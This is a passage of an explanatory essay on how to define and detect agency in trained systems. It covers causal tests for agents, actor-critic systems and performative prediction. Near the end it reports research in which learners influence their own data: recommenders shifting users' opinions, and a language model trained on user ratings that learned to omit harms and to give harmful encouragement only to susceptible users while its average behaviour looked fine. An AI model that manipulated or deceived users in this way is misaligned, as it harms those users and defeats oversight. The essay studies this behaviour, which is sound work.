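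The assumption about ties matters for the second condition on terminal edges. When the mouse's choice has no effect, left and right are equally good, and a mouse that drifted between them could seem to respond to the cheese. Real training runs are very random and may well drift this way. They also get stuck in poor policies, which the best-response assumption excludes.

The test depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. Yet whether something adapts in this way is much of what one would hope to learn from the test. Kenton and colleagues present the assumption as a weak version of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent.

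The second algorithm will also find a decision under looser conditions, though it may then report others that aren't real. The model must include a utility, or a step on the way to one, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. These conditions are closer to what someone could check on a real training run.

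### The run adapts and the policy doesn't

A very simple reinforcement learner could take the mouse's place. Suppose it goes each way 1,000 times, counts how often it finds cheese, and from then on goes whichever way led to cheese more often. It will find cheese about 700 times on the right and about 300 times on the left, so it ends with the policy "always go right".

If q had been 0.1 during training, the counts would have been reversed and the run would have produced the policy "always go left". The training run therefore adapts to how its actions affect the world. If q changes only after training, the frozen policy keeps going right and finds cheese in 30% of trials instead of 70%. So Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but say that the learned policy, in general, is not one.

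Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat, which fails the test on its own because it wouldn't adjust to a heater that cools the room. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. They concede that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

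Okasha's view of evolution, described earlier, was nearly the reverse. He accepted treating organisms as agents, within limits, but not natural selection. However, he was asking which way of talking misleads biologists, while Kenton and colleagues ask which system would have turned out differently if its actions had different effects.

The wider boundary suits their practical purpose. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use causal diagrams to relate a training set-up to the incentives it creates, so that designers can see risks before they train anything. A designer at that stage has no policy to inspect and needs to know what the training would adapt to. For example, the designer of a recommender system needs to know whether training would adapt to how easily users' opinions shift.

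But the wider boundary also includes many ordinary objects. A bottle cap and its designer together pass the test, because the designer would have made the cap wider if bottles had wider necks. A rock that happens to block a pipe still fails, because nobody shaped it for the pipe. Once the creation process is included, the test is good at distinguishing design from accident but much less good at distinguishing agents from tools.

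### Turner's case for the word "policy"

The alignment researcher Alex Turner also objects to calling trained policies agents, for a different reason. Reinforcement learning researchers call whatever they train an "agent", and already did by 1995, long before modern deep learning. They didn't adopt the word after studying which training methods produce systems that plan. Turner therefore thinks the name is no evidence about what a trained network does, and compares using it to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before investigating.

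Turner uses "policy" as a neutral alternative because it describes what a trained network does without implying how the network does it. Turner would call the computation behind a policy agentic if it turned out to involve planning towards a goal represented inside the network.

This is a mechanistic test, and it can disagree with the causal definition in both directions. The simple learner in the mouse's place keeps two counts and picks the larger, so its training run adapts to the cheese without planning. A frozen chess program that searches ahead for winning positions does plan, but it would go on choosing moves as before if somebody changed how the knight moves without updating the program's internal rules.

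Turner accepts that reinforcement learning might make agency more likely. It works on games and robotics, which seem to call for independent action, and it lets trainers reward behaviour that they could not have demonstrated. A policy's behaviour also often determines the data it trains on next. Turner considers all of this weak evidence, and gives more weight to the fact that animals, including people, seem to learn in a similar way, and people sometimes pursue goals. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from earlier training into the pursuit of goals, but doesn't think reinforcement learning is much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network, or that avoiding it would make a system safe.

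One person who replied to Turner thought it was a category mistake to call a policy an agent, and would use the word for the whole embodied system, such as a robot. Roman Leventov raised a similar point about the causal definition in a comment on the forum post where Kenton and colleagues announced their paper. A learned policy is either an abstract description of behaviour or a stored copy of that description, and Leventov thought neither could intuitively be an agent. That is fair, since "always go right" does nothing until something carries it out. But a robot that follows the frozen policy still fails the counterfactual test, because it will keep going right after the cheese has moved.

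### The causal test on the two-point regression

Kenton and colleagues don't apply their test to curve fitting, but the regression on the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) is small enough to try it on. The causal model needs object-level variables for the fitted w, the pair of predictions it gives, and the loss. The mechanism for w is the program that sets it. The mechanism for the predictions is the rule that multiplies each x by w, and the mechanism for the loss is the rule that scores the predictions against the data.

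A descent program can take the prediction rule and the loss as inputs and start each run at w = 0. If its steps shrink during the run, changing the loss from squared to absolute error moves its answer from 1.6 to 1.5, so there is an edge from the loss mechanism to the program. The loss affects nothing else in the model, so the first condition holds. The second can be checked by fixing both predictions at 5 for every value of w. Every loss then has a slope of zero with respect to w, and the program stays at 0 whichever loss it receives. Because the program no longer responds to the loss, the edge is terminal. By this test, w is a decision, the loss is a utility, and the descent program is an agent.

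The predictions correspond to the mouse's position. If the prediction rule adds 1 to every prediction, the program moves to w = 1, because both points lie on y = x + 1. But if the loss is constant regardless of the predictions, its slope is zero and the program no longer responds to the prediction rule.

The fixed formula returns 8/5 under every one of these changes, so it has no incoming edge and makes no decision. A descent program with the slope 5w − 8 typed into it also fails the test. A solver that accepts any smooth loss and finds where the slope is zero changes its answer from 1.6 to about 1.64 if fourth powers replace the squares in the loss. This solver passes the test as long as it returns a fixed default when every w is equally good. The test thus separates programs that receive the loss as input from programs with the loss built in, and gradient descent can be written either way.

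The edge isn't terminal, even though the formula responds to the data, which partly determine the loss. Changing the second point to (2, 4) moves the formula's answer from 1.6 to 2. But the formula gives the same two answers for these data sets when the predictions are again made to ignore w, although no value of w is then better than any other. The second condition rules out a response that persists when w has no effect. In this respect the causal test is stricter than asking whether a program's output changes with its objective.

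The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the loss but keeps the predictions, the descent program still responds to the rule that adds 1, and the algorithm labels the predictions as the utility. If the model leaves out the predictions too, only w remains, and the program no longer appears to be an agent because it has nothing to respond to. Conversely, adding a statistician who would replace the formula on hearing of the new loss makes the combined system respond, just as adding the designers does for the thermostat.

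Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermometer. Their full model contains a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the reading is correct. The blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and becomes the blueprint's utility if the model omits the reading. They accept that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables.

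Few people would call a short curve-fitting program an agent just because it accepts a loss as an input. Kenton and colleagues say their definition requires much less than those based on planning or self-awareness, and this program shows how little is needed. The test also doesn't distinguish degrees of agency, as one reader of the paper complained, so a system that responds in the right way once counts as much as one that always behaves flexibly.

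### Who draws the boundaries

Ryan Carey, who had worked on causal models of agents' incentives, accepted that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms. But he objected that physical systems don't come with this division, so someone has to decide what counts as a policy and whether anything that shapes it represents the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle would have to be before its decision to fight counted as a response to the likely outcome. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the paper shows more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

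One of the paper's authors replied that the method does rely on a division of the variables, but that a repeated game supplies a natural one. An appendix describes a learner that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. The modeller then removes the first round's choice and reward from the graph, which leaves a direct link from the mechanism behind the first reward to the policy in the second round. Merging the matching mechanisms of the two rounds gives a graph in which the policy responds to the reward mechanism, and the algorithm correctly labels the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

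This works for the mouse, whose trials start and end at obvious points, but it leaves open what counts as the policy. The simple learner that replaced the mouse always runs the same code, which tries each direction 1,000 times and then takes the better one. The policy adapts to where the cheese is if it is only the direction the learner settles on, but not if it is the whole rule. Both descriptions of the program are correct, and the same choice arises for a frozen network that learns from its prompt.

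Leventov also saw no clear boundary between mechanisms and object-level variables. He argued that a mechanism may be a product of the modeller's imagination if the modeller can't intervene on it and only infers it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He worried more about the assumption that policies change only between rounds. People can change their policy after a single event, and others anticipate this. A model that rules this out could mislead anyone using it to reason about a system that reflects on its own plans.

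The test also takes a lot of computation. The mouse model has six variables, counting the mechanisms. If each had only two settings, checking all 30 ordered pairs against every setting of the other four would take up to 480 comparisons. With 20 variables, it would take up to about 100 million. In a reply about this problem, Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones. He expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not the number of agents or which variables are decisions and utilities, and he had no results to confirm it.

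One author, responding to a worry like Carey's about practicality, saw the main value of this work as conceptual. Even if nobody runs it, an experiment that is possible in principle makes the assumptions in an argument about agency definite enough to examine. The claims also became more cautious. The original abstract presented an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, while the later abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, presents one for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

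### Proper agents

According to the reply to Carey, a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, because evolution under other conditions would have given people other reflexes. The thermostat gets its agency from its designers in much the same way. The reply treats the ant's decision to fight like the reflex. This is consistent with the definition, but it treats evolution as a kind of decision-maker, a way of talking that Okasha warned against.

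The author then suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't. The author described these thoughts as half-developed and gave no formal definition. Still, the category addresses much of what is odd about the verdict on training, because it depends on whether a system can adapt as it is, without anyone redesigning or retraining it.

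Another reader of the paper proposed a test case for this idea. Suppose the cheese is always on the left during training, but the policy can see the grid and learns to move towards the cheese wherever it is. If the cheese later moves to the right, this policy goes right. The reader thought this policy should count as an agent, unlike one that always goes left.

Whether it does may depend on which change the experimenter makes. With p at 0.75, stepping towards visible cheese succeeds 75% of the time whichever side the cheese is on, so the same rule still works when the cheese moves. If p then drops to 0.25, that rule succeeds only 25% of the time, and stepping away from the cheese would succeed 75% of the time. A policy that keeps stepping towards the cheese has learned to respond to where the cheese is, but not to what its own steps do. To count as a proper agent, it would have to start stepping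 the other way after repeatedly landing on the wrong side, without further training.

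## An actor-critic system: one agent or two

Whether a learner counts as one agent can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe it. Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, are an example because they divide the learning between two parts. The actor chooses actions, the critic predicts how much reward each one will bring, and the actor shifts towards those with the highest predictions.

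An actor-critic system could replace the mouse on ice. The action, A, is a step left or right. The state, S, is the square where the mouse lands, and the reward, R, is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The critic's output, Q, lists a predicted reward for each action. At the original settings, a well-trained critic outputs the mouse's chances of finding cheese, 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the actor goes right.

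Kenton and colleagues give the actor and the critic separate utilities. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. For a step right, the reward is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, and the best fixed prediction is 0.70. Its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1.

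The whole system learns to find cheese, although neither part maximizes reward. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction. The critic is scored on accuracy, so it does as well by correctly predicting 0.30 for a step left as by correctly predicting 0.70 for a step right.

### Counting the agents

The causal test changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed. Suppose an experimenter lowers p to 0.25, which makes left the better choice, but freezes the critic's predictions. The critic still outputs 0.70 for right, so the actor still goes right and doesn't respond to the change in the ice.

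If the experimenter instead fixes the actor to a policy that tries both directions, the critic learns to swap its two predictions, so it does respond to the ice. The critic would stop responding if the reward no longer depended on where the mouse landed, which means the mouse's position is not one of its utilities.

Changing how Y and W are computed shows that they are utilities, because the actor and critic adapt. If Y became the negative of the critic's prediction, the actor would choose the step with the lowest prediction. If W rewarded predictions of twice the reward, the critic would double its predictions. The resulting terminal edges connect the actor's choice A with Y and the critic's prediction Q with W. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the algorithm finds two agents.

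If we remove Q, Y and W from the model, only the action A, the state and the reward R remain. The experimenter no longer holds the critic fixed, because the critic isn't in the model. When the ice changes, the critic relearns, the actor adjusts to it, and the mouse goes left. The action therefore responds to the ice and to the placement of the cheese, as the original mouse's choice did. The algorithm labels A a decision and R its utility, and finds one agent.

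Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate, one with less detail than the other. In a comment on their post, Roman Leventov tried to model a standard textbook version of the algorithm and thought a single agent fitted best, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the action.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an argument for the simpler graph that was absent from Kenton and colleagues' work. In the paper, a coarse model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if changing a mechanism in the detailed model and translating the outcome into coarse terms gives the same probabilities as translating the change first and then running the coarse model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent graph meets this condition for the actor-critic system, and that its single agent maximizes the reward. The system is therefore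 two agents in the detailed model and one in the coarse model.

### A graph with only the critic as an agent

One incorrect graph of the system treats the critic as the only agent and the action as an ordinary variable. This seems reasonable because the actor only follows the critic's evaluations. Kenton and colleagues credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out this graph in 2019.

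Christiano worried about a method for reading a system's incentives off such a graph. Under this method, a lone agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. Here the path runs from Q through Y to W and bypasses the state and the reward. An analyst would conclude that the system has no incentive to control where the mouse goes or whether it finds cheese, even though the system learns to go wherever cheese is likely. The path through the state and reward is missing because the critic influences the action through learning over many trials, which appears only as a link between mechanisms.

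The causal test reveals the error, which Kenton and colleagues describe as a failure to model A as a decision and Y as its utility. Correcting this isn't enough to restore the missing incentive, because the actor's own path also bypasses the state, running straight from A to Y. Kenton and colleagues say that the method for single agents doesn't apply to a graph with two, and that researchers would need a new one to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. In the one-agent graph, the path from A to R runs through the state, S, so the existing method finds the incentive. This less detailed graph is therefore more useful to a designer who wants to know what the system will try to change in the world.

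### What the observer has to choose

The dependence on a choice of variables falls under a broader claim that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They use four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier philosophical work. An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and these four choices together make up a reference frame.

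An observer could draw the agent's boundary around the actor alone, leaving the critic in its environment, or around both. The choice affects which policy is best. Suppose a faulty critic outputs 0.80 for left and 0.70 for right. The best policy for the actor alone is to go left, because its utility is the critic's prediction, but the best policy for the pair is still to go right. The boundary may even cut through a single neural network. Abel and colleagues cite an argument by Nan Jiang that a learner could include every layer of its network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers.

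To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. For less obvious cases they use the causal test, whose result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the actor-critic system, this choice changes the number of agents more easily than it changes whether there are any. As with the regression, leaving out the utility only makes the system appear to pursue something else, here a position instead of cheese. Agency disappears only if the modeller leaves out everything the action affects.

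An observer has more freedom in attributing goals. A frozen actor that always goes right could have the goal of finding cheese, of maximizing the predicted reward, or just of going right. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and that any behaviour is optimal if every outcome earns zero reward. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Experiments during training can rule out some goals. Moving the cheese would show that the learner's goal isn't just to go right, and corrupting the critic would show that the actor follows the predictions even when they lead away from the cheese.

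Whether the actor is adaptive depends on whether the observer considers its policy or the rule that updates it. As with the simple learner that replaced the mouse, only the policy changes during training. A more generous observer might call even a frozen policy adaptive if its output changes with its input.

### Relative or arbitrary

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of an objective property of the system.

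Velocity seems to be a counterexample to this inference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train travelling at 30 metres per second, the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Both figures are objective once the frame is fixed, though neither is the passenger's true velocity. Adding or subtracting 30 converts one into the other.

Agency under the causal test is objective in a limited sense. Anyone who chooses the same variables and runs the same experiments should find the same decisions and utilities, and preferring the critic-only graph doesn't make it correct. The choice of boundary is even less of a problem for this objectivity, because the actor and the whole system are different things, so it isn't surprising that they have different goals. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, but say that their argument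 doesn't rest on it alone.

The comparison with velocity fails because a known rule converts velocities between frames, while no one has shown that a similar rule connects every reasonable pair of frames for describing agents. The abstraction that Jørgensen and colleagues construct connects two frames, but only in one direction, since nobody can recover the critic from a graph that omits it. Abel and colleagues do not define a frame mathematically or formally prove their claim. Goals are also more arbitrary than velocities, because many goals can fit the same behaviour equally well even after the observer has chosen a boundary and a set of variables.

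Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that should not depend on the observer. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states but process information by fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity.

On one account, only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough. An actor-critic system qualifies while it is learning.

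This condition seems to need a frame too. If an observer counts the system's parameters as part of its internal state, a fixed update rule governs that state and the same learner falls into Class II. The paper's own examples show how much the classification depends on the description. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off. The difference may be that some thermostats remember whether the heater is already running.

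### Choosing a frame that predicts

Observers must choose a frame, and Abel and colleagues suggest turning Dennett's intentional stance into a rule for choosing one based on how well it predicts or explains. They leave the details to future work. For the actor-critic system, the best frame would then depend on what the observer wants to predict. The one-agent graph is the simplest way to predict where the mouse will go if the cheese moves and training continues. The two-agent graph is better if somebody might tamper with the critic, because the one-agent graph has no variable to represent the tampering.

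Jørgensen and colleagues use predictive success to decide when a group counts as an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility. They compared these predictions with a baseline prediction that pollution levels would not change.

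The agent model's error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's when each country adopted the median vote, and 95% lower under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, in which voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. That result is weak evidence that such a country isn't an agent, because the predictions relied on a neural network to translate citizens' preferences into a national utility, and the network may have learned the translation badly.

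In this model, both the citizens and the countries are agents. This meets one demand from *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. One speaker complains that the field lacks a good mathematical account of such systems, and wants one in which the whole is the same type of object as its parts. An account in which agents vote and produce only a contract would therefore not be enough.

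Jørgensen and colleagues also try to avoid finding agents everywhere. Any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, but describing it that way doesn't help predict its behaviour. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that a variable in a coarse model can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it respond to anything, provided that the translation between the models preserves all the information about the agent's direct causes. Under these conditions, a coarser model can still merge an actor and a critic into one agent.

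### Whether behaviour can separate agents from other things

Prediction matters because mere consistency with a goal is too easy to achieve. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for beliefs and a goal that would make this behaviour optimal. An imaginary environment represents both mathematically, by supplying the system's inputs and registering success or failure at each step. The system's behaviour is optimal if it maximizes the chance of at least one success. The imaginary environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

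McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some imaginary environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. For any deterministic policy, a theorist can invent an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. For example, a frozen actor that always steps right is uniquely optimal in a world where one step left puts the cheese permanently out of reach.

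A rock that never moves also passes the test of having a unique interpretation. An actor that steps left at random 10% of the time fails, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. So the test separates deterministic systems from random ones, not agents from non-agents. Even that division can fail for systems with limited memory, because a random policy is sometimes the only optimal one for them.

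McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by a special feature of their behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether Orseau and colleagues' test can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since the test assumes from the start that both classes are well defined.

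The theorem shows that the existence of an interpretation is no evidence of agency, but some interpretations may still be better than others. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the belief "I must act exactly as I do or fail" would often help to explain a real agent. They say their framework can't yet rank interpretations, but suspect that limits on memory and computation may eventually help. Orseau and colleagues already favour goals with short descriptions, which counts against a goal that merely lists everything the system does. However, which descriptions are short depends on the language the observer uses.

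The causal test avoids the problem because it relies on experiments instead of interpretations. A rock fails the test no matter what beliefs a theorist attributes to it. An actor-critic system that is still learning passes at either level of detail.

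## Learners whose predictions change their own data

An actor-critic system acts on its surroundings by design. A program that only makes predictions can also affect its surroundings, because people respond to published predictions. The program may then learn from data that it helped to create, even though its training usually treats the data as given.

Suppose a program publishes a prediction, θ, of some outcome. The outcome always has mean 1, but the prediction changes its variance, which is θ². The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, or θ² + (1 − θ)².

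If the program refits on fresh data, the outcomes average 1, so it publishes 1. The next batch also averages 1, so the prediction stays there, with an expected squared error of 1. A program that accounted for its effect on outcomes would publish 0.5. That prediction is too low by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it also reduces the variance of the outcomes to 0.25, so the total is 0.5.

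*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that result from using that model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that result from using it, no other model has a lower expected loss, so retraining returns the same model. In the earlier example, 0.5 is performatively optimal and 1 is performatively stable.

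### Where retraining ends up

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeating cycle in which someone optimizes the model and its use then shifts the data. The cycle doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so refitting makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

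"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges if ε < γ/β. The constant ε limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error on a single prediction, γ and β are both 2, so the proof guarantees convergence when ε is below 1. In the variance example, ε is about 0.8 if the outcome follows a normal distribution.

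Retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In one of their examples, the outcome z equals 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each refit sets θ to the latest z, which shrinks θ by a quarter, so θ approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a learner that first estimates how the data depend on the model, then picks the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. In the variance example, such a learner would find 0.5.

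A learner that anticipates its influence on the data can make less truthful predictions. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version of the example, the program publishes 0.5 + θ as the chance of heads when a certain sign is present, and the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. When the sign is absent, heads and tails are swapped. With the sign present, the stable program publishes 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal program publishes 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its squared error is slightly lower than the stable program's because its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

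*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also examines whether such predictors are valuable. In the variance example, a prediction of 1 is right on average but has twice the error of a prediction of 0.5.

### An outer loop that keeps the best scores

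A training process can find 0.5 even if no program in it anticipates anything. Suppose an outer loop runs four copies of the refitting program, each with its own copy of the outcome, and each refit moves a prediction only part of the way towards the observed mean. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, their expected errors are 0.68, 0.5, 0.68 and 1. The loop overwrites the worst program with a copy of the best, so two programs predict 0.5.

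Each program still drifts towards 1 between the loop's interventions. If the loop can also change step sizes, it will select small ones, which keep a program near 0.5 for longer. Neither the programs nor the loop calculates how a prediction affects the variance. The loop only compares scores, which already include that effect.

The counterfactual test shows which process steers the outcome. If the variance were (2 − θ)², the loop would favour predictions near 1.5, where the error would be lowest. If the variance were constant, it would favour 1. Refitting moves towards 1 in every case, so only the loop responds to how predictions affect the variance. A refitting program may still count as an agent with respect to its loss, as the descent program did on the two-point regression, but it doesn't steer the outcome.

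### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran early experiments to test for this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues designed two simple "unit tests", which a learner fails if it acts on the incentive.

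In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step. Both have mean 0, so the best immediate predictions are 0 and 0. But if the prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will have no variance on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error, but it lowers the total error over the two steps if the first number's usual variance is larger than 0.25. Gradient descent on the present error doesn't favor the higher prediction, because the later reduction isn't part of that error.

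The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays a player more but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. The learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next, so always cooperating earns 0 a round and always defecting earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the learner count only the present reward, so it should defect. They wanted it to defect because a learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change its future data.

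The outer loop was population-based training, which ran many learners in parallel. It scored each learner on the last step of each interval, then replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly adjusted hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

The standard learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training and large populations, even though the loss and rewards were the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

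One explanation is that an outer loop evaluates results over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a loop that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, and that earlier cooperation raises its present reward.

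In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest score in the population. Once the copy has also defected twice in a row, both score below the cooperators, and the loop starts replacing them with copies of cooperators.

The same correlation can affect a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time even though it ignored future rewards. It usually repeated whichever action it currently preferred, so it mostly compared repeated cooperation, worth 0, with repeated defection, worth −0.5. The learner always defected unless it started with an artificial memory of defection and a first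 round that followed cooperation. With that start, some runs were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. Ignoring future rewards therefore does not always prevent a learner from behaving as if it valued them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Population-based training, which scored 20 learners on accuracy every ten steps, reached accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also shifted users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. Shift was built into the simulation, so the experiment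 shows that population-based training increased it, not that it created it.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if one learner invests in the future, another gets the benefit. With swapping, the results of both unit tests were close to those without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the recommender. The researchers think this is because the copies become different enough to require different behaviour. Swapping would not help in the variance example either, because each prediction there affects the outcome it is scored on.

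### A recommender that maximizes predicted clicks

Another approach is to stop rewarding the recommender for changing its users' opinions. Everitt and other researchers proposed maximizing the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In their causal diagram, the user's later opinion has no effect on the predicted clicks, so under the usual analysis the recommender has no incentive to influence that opinion.

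Kenton and colleagues showed that this conclusion depends on how the user model was fitted. Suppose new users with moderate opinions click on 40% of moderate articles and 30% of extreme ones, but regular exposure to extreme articles raises their click rate on them to 50%. A model fitted to long-run records will predict 50% for extreme articles, so the recommender will show those. If exposure didn't change people's opinions, the records would give 30%, and the recommender would show moderate articles.

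The recommender's policy therefore responds to how people's opinions shift, even though it never observes the shift. In the causal model, changing the mechanism for opinions (the rule for how content affects them) changes the mechanism for predicted clicks, which changes the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users. A model fitted only to each user's first click would predict 30% in both cases, which would remove this dependence. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and the others probably had a different fitting procedure in mind, but the original diagram can't distinguish the two. They conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the mechanisms for decisions are the only ones that respond to other mechanisms.

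### Language models that learn from their users

Researchers have since looked for similar effects in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the scenario closest to Krueger's tests, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

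The model learned to leave out the harms, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In a separate therapy scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users while behaving appropriately with the rest, so its average behaviour would have looked fine.

These experiments changed what users did within a conversation, but not their tastes between rounds of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where those tastes also change. In each round, users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the next model trains on the picks, and users' preferences move towards what the new model produces.

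Small advantages can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are cheerful, and users choose the cheerful one 60% of the time when they see one of each kind. If users choose from random pairs, 64.8% of their picks will be cheerful, rising to 69.4% after another round of training and choosing, even if their tastes stay the same. Wei and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on such picks, an output with a large enough initial lead eventually displaces all others and preferences become fixed on it. Mixing in enough outside data each round leads to a single equilibrium, whatever the starting point. They checked the theory on image generators and the language model GPT-2. This outcome is more like refitting settling at 1 than an outer loop favouring 0.5, because nothing selects among models by their long-run results.

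*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training language models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. Gemma changed little and nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Llama changed most, and its predictions afterwards partly described its behaviour before training. On one benchmark, the models got better at predicting themselves, but a simple average of other models' behaviour also became a better predictor, because training had made each model more typical. Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the models becoming easier to predict.

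### Short horizons as a remedy

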